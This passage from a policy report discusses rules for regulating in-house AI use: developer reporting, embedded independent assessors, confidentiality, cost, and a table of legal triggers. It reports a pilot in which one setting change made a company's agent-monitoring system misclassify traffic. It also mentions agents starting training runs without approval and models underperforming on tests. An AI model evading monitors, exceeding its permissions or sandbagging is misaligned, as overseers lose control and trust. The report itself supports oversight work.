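The proposal would have developers report whenever their in-house use changed significantly, and at least every 90 days. They would have to report a new privileged use even if they thought their existing safety case covered the risk, a stricter rule than the IAPS decision tree's. The public would get a summary, and regulators or trusted evaluators would get the details.

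Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies unwilling to disclose everything prioritise four things: the behaviours they monitor and how they plan to respond, how their in-house models differ from public ones, their safeguards, and the proportion of training-software changes that experts review. Only the last would help much in telling use C from use E. The list omits the length of unsteered work and the prohibited uses, both of which a law on research automation would need.

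Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify these reports, but think developers have little incentive to mislead because a written record could later be used against them. That risk deters false statements more than vague ones, since a report of "appropriate human oversight" of a company's agents contains almost nothing that anyone could later disprove.

### Assessors with employee-like access

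*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a September paper from the research organisation GovAI, addresses the verification problem. It proposes that independent assessors work inside the company, with access to its systems, staff and documents comparable to that of employees who do similar work.

METR ran the first pilot in March 2026, when one staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents. Changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify an agent's traffic, which made that traffic much less likely to be monitored. METR considered this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. Anthropic didn't know about the flaw, so it could not have disclosed it in a written report.

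The next assessment was more constrained. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had behaved in the Hugging Face incident. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material to review that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded assessors.

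Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend continuous assessment of three areas: the monitoring of in-house agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and the models' alignment. Assessing permissions is the most directly relevant to a legal definition. An assessor could try to make an agent start a training run without approval, to find out what the agent can do as well as what the company's policy allows.

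Under the proposal, assessors would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and the assessors would say whether any redaction affected their conclusions. Redactions to METR's later study of acceleration at Anthropic show why this disclosure matters. Assessors would take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board or another oversight body, and eventually to the government if nothing else worked.

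These arrangements are voluntary. The FRONTIER Act would give licensed assessors a legal right to see records and systems and to speak to staff, but only at developers above its highest revenue and spending thresholds. The assessors would have to describe any material limit on their access and send each report to the government and the company at the same time.

### Confidentiality and cost

Developers have good reasons to worry about confidentiality. Details of how they divide computing power could reveal a new training run months before the model's release, and a competitor that learned of a shift toward in-house research might speed up its own research. An assessor working on site might also overhear conversations about unrelated work.

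For written reports, Charnock and colleagues suggest delayed publication, summary figures and private channels. California already exempts catastrophic-risk summaries from its public records law. When assessors work on site, developers can give them company laptops, keep them away from unrelated teams and screen whatever they take out. Working on site may be safer than remote testing, which can involve sending access credentials over the internet. These measures protect documents better than know-how, because nobody can screen what an assessor remembers. A waiting period before assessors may join a competitor would help. Some senior American bank examiners have to wait a year before working for a bank they supervised.

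Reputation is harder to protect. Charnock, Williams and colleagues accept that developers will largely have to bear the reputational risk, since an assessment that could never embarrass anyone would provide little assurance. They mention that a contract could let a developer withdraw before publication. A law shouldn't allow this, because the companies with the worst findings would have the most reason to withdraw. Charnock, Williams and colleagues also note that voluntary assessment exposes cooperative companies to legal risks that others avoid, which is an argument for making it compulsory.

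The cost to developers seems manageable. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the reporting cost to come from the initial inventory of a company's in-house models. Embedded assessors need vetting, equipment and staff time, but so do new employees. A failure can set a company back further, as the Hugging Face incident did when it slowed OpenAI's model development. Qualified assessors are scarcer than money. METR's study at Anthropic used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, so continuous work on that scale at five companies would need 12 or 13 people. That is a lot for the small organisations that would have to supply them, and it might take people away from testing models before release.

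### Ranking the triggers by how easily an outsider could check them

The Institute for Law & AI considers training compute easy to verify, capabilities much harder, and risk harder still. For in-house use, Kwon and Casper's mechanical limits are easier to check than tests of what a system does. The table ranks the triggers in laws and researchers' proposals from easiest to hardest to check.

| Trigger | Evidence | Main difficulty | Separates use A from use E? |
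|---|---|---|---|
| Release to outsiders | Public announcements, customers | Private access for a few partners | No, misses both |
| Company revenue or spending | Audited accounts | Splitting costs among subsidiaries | No |
| Training compute | Training records, chip use | Deciding which computing counts | No |
| In-house users or computing used to run a model | Login and usage records | Splitting use among model variants | Not reliably |
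| Permission to start large training runs without approval | Access settings, run records, live tests | Ways round the controls | Yes |
| Absence of meaningful human approval | Planted flaws, review times | Reviewers who suspect a test | Yes |
| Automation level of a system | Work records, interviews | Judging who really leads | Yes |
| Delegated share | Graded sample of all tasks | Choice of tasks and grader | No |
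| Capability to automate research | Tests with good tools | Underperformance, weak tests | No |
| Acceleration caused by AI | Years of internal data | Baseline and cause | No |

Training compute ranks below the accounts because the rules for counting it are less settled than they look. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include computing used to generate training data, or computing wasted on a run that failed and restarted. A legislature or regulator has to settle such questions before an inspector can check the total.

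Capability ranks low partly because, as Ball and Ramakrishnan warn, developers have a reason not to look for a dangerous ability if finding one triggers the law. A permission creates less of this problem because the developer has to grant it before the agents can do the work.

"Extensively" doesn't belong in the table because an outsider can't check it until someone defines it. Among the triggers that separate use A from use E, permission to start training runs is the easiest to check. An inspector with the run records could find a training run that no person had approved. To learn whether the agents could start one without leaving a record, the inspector would probably need an assessor inside the company.
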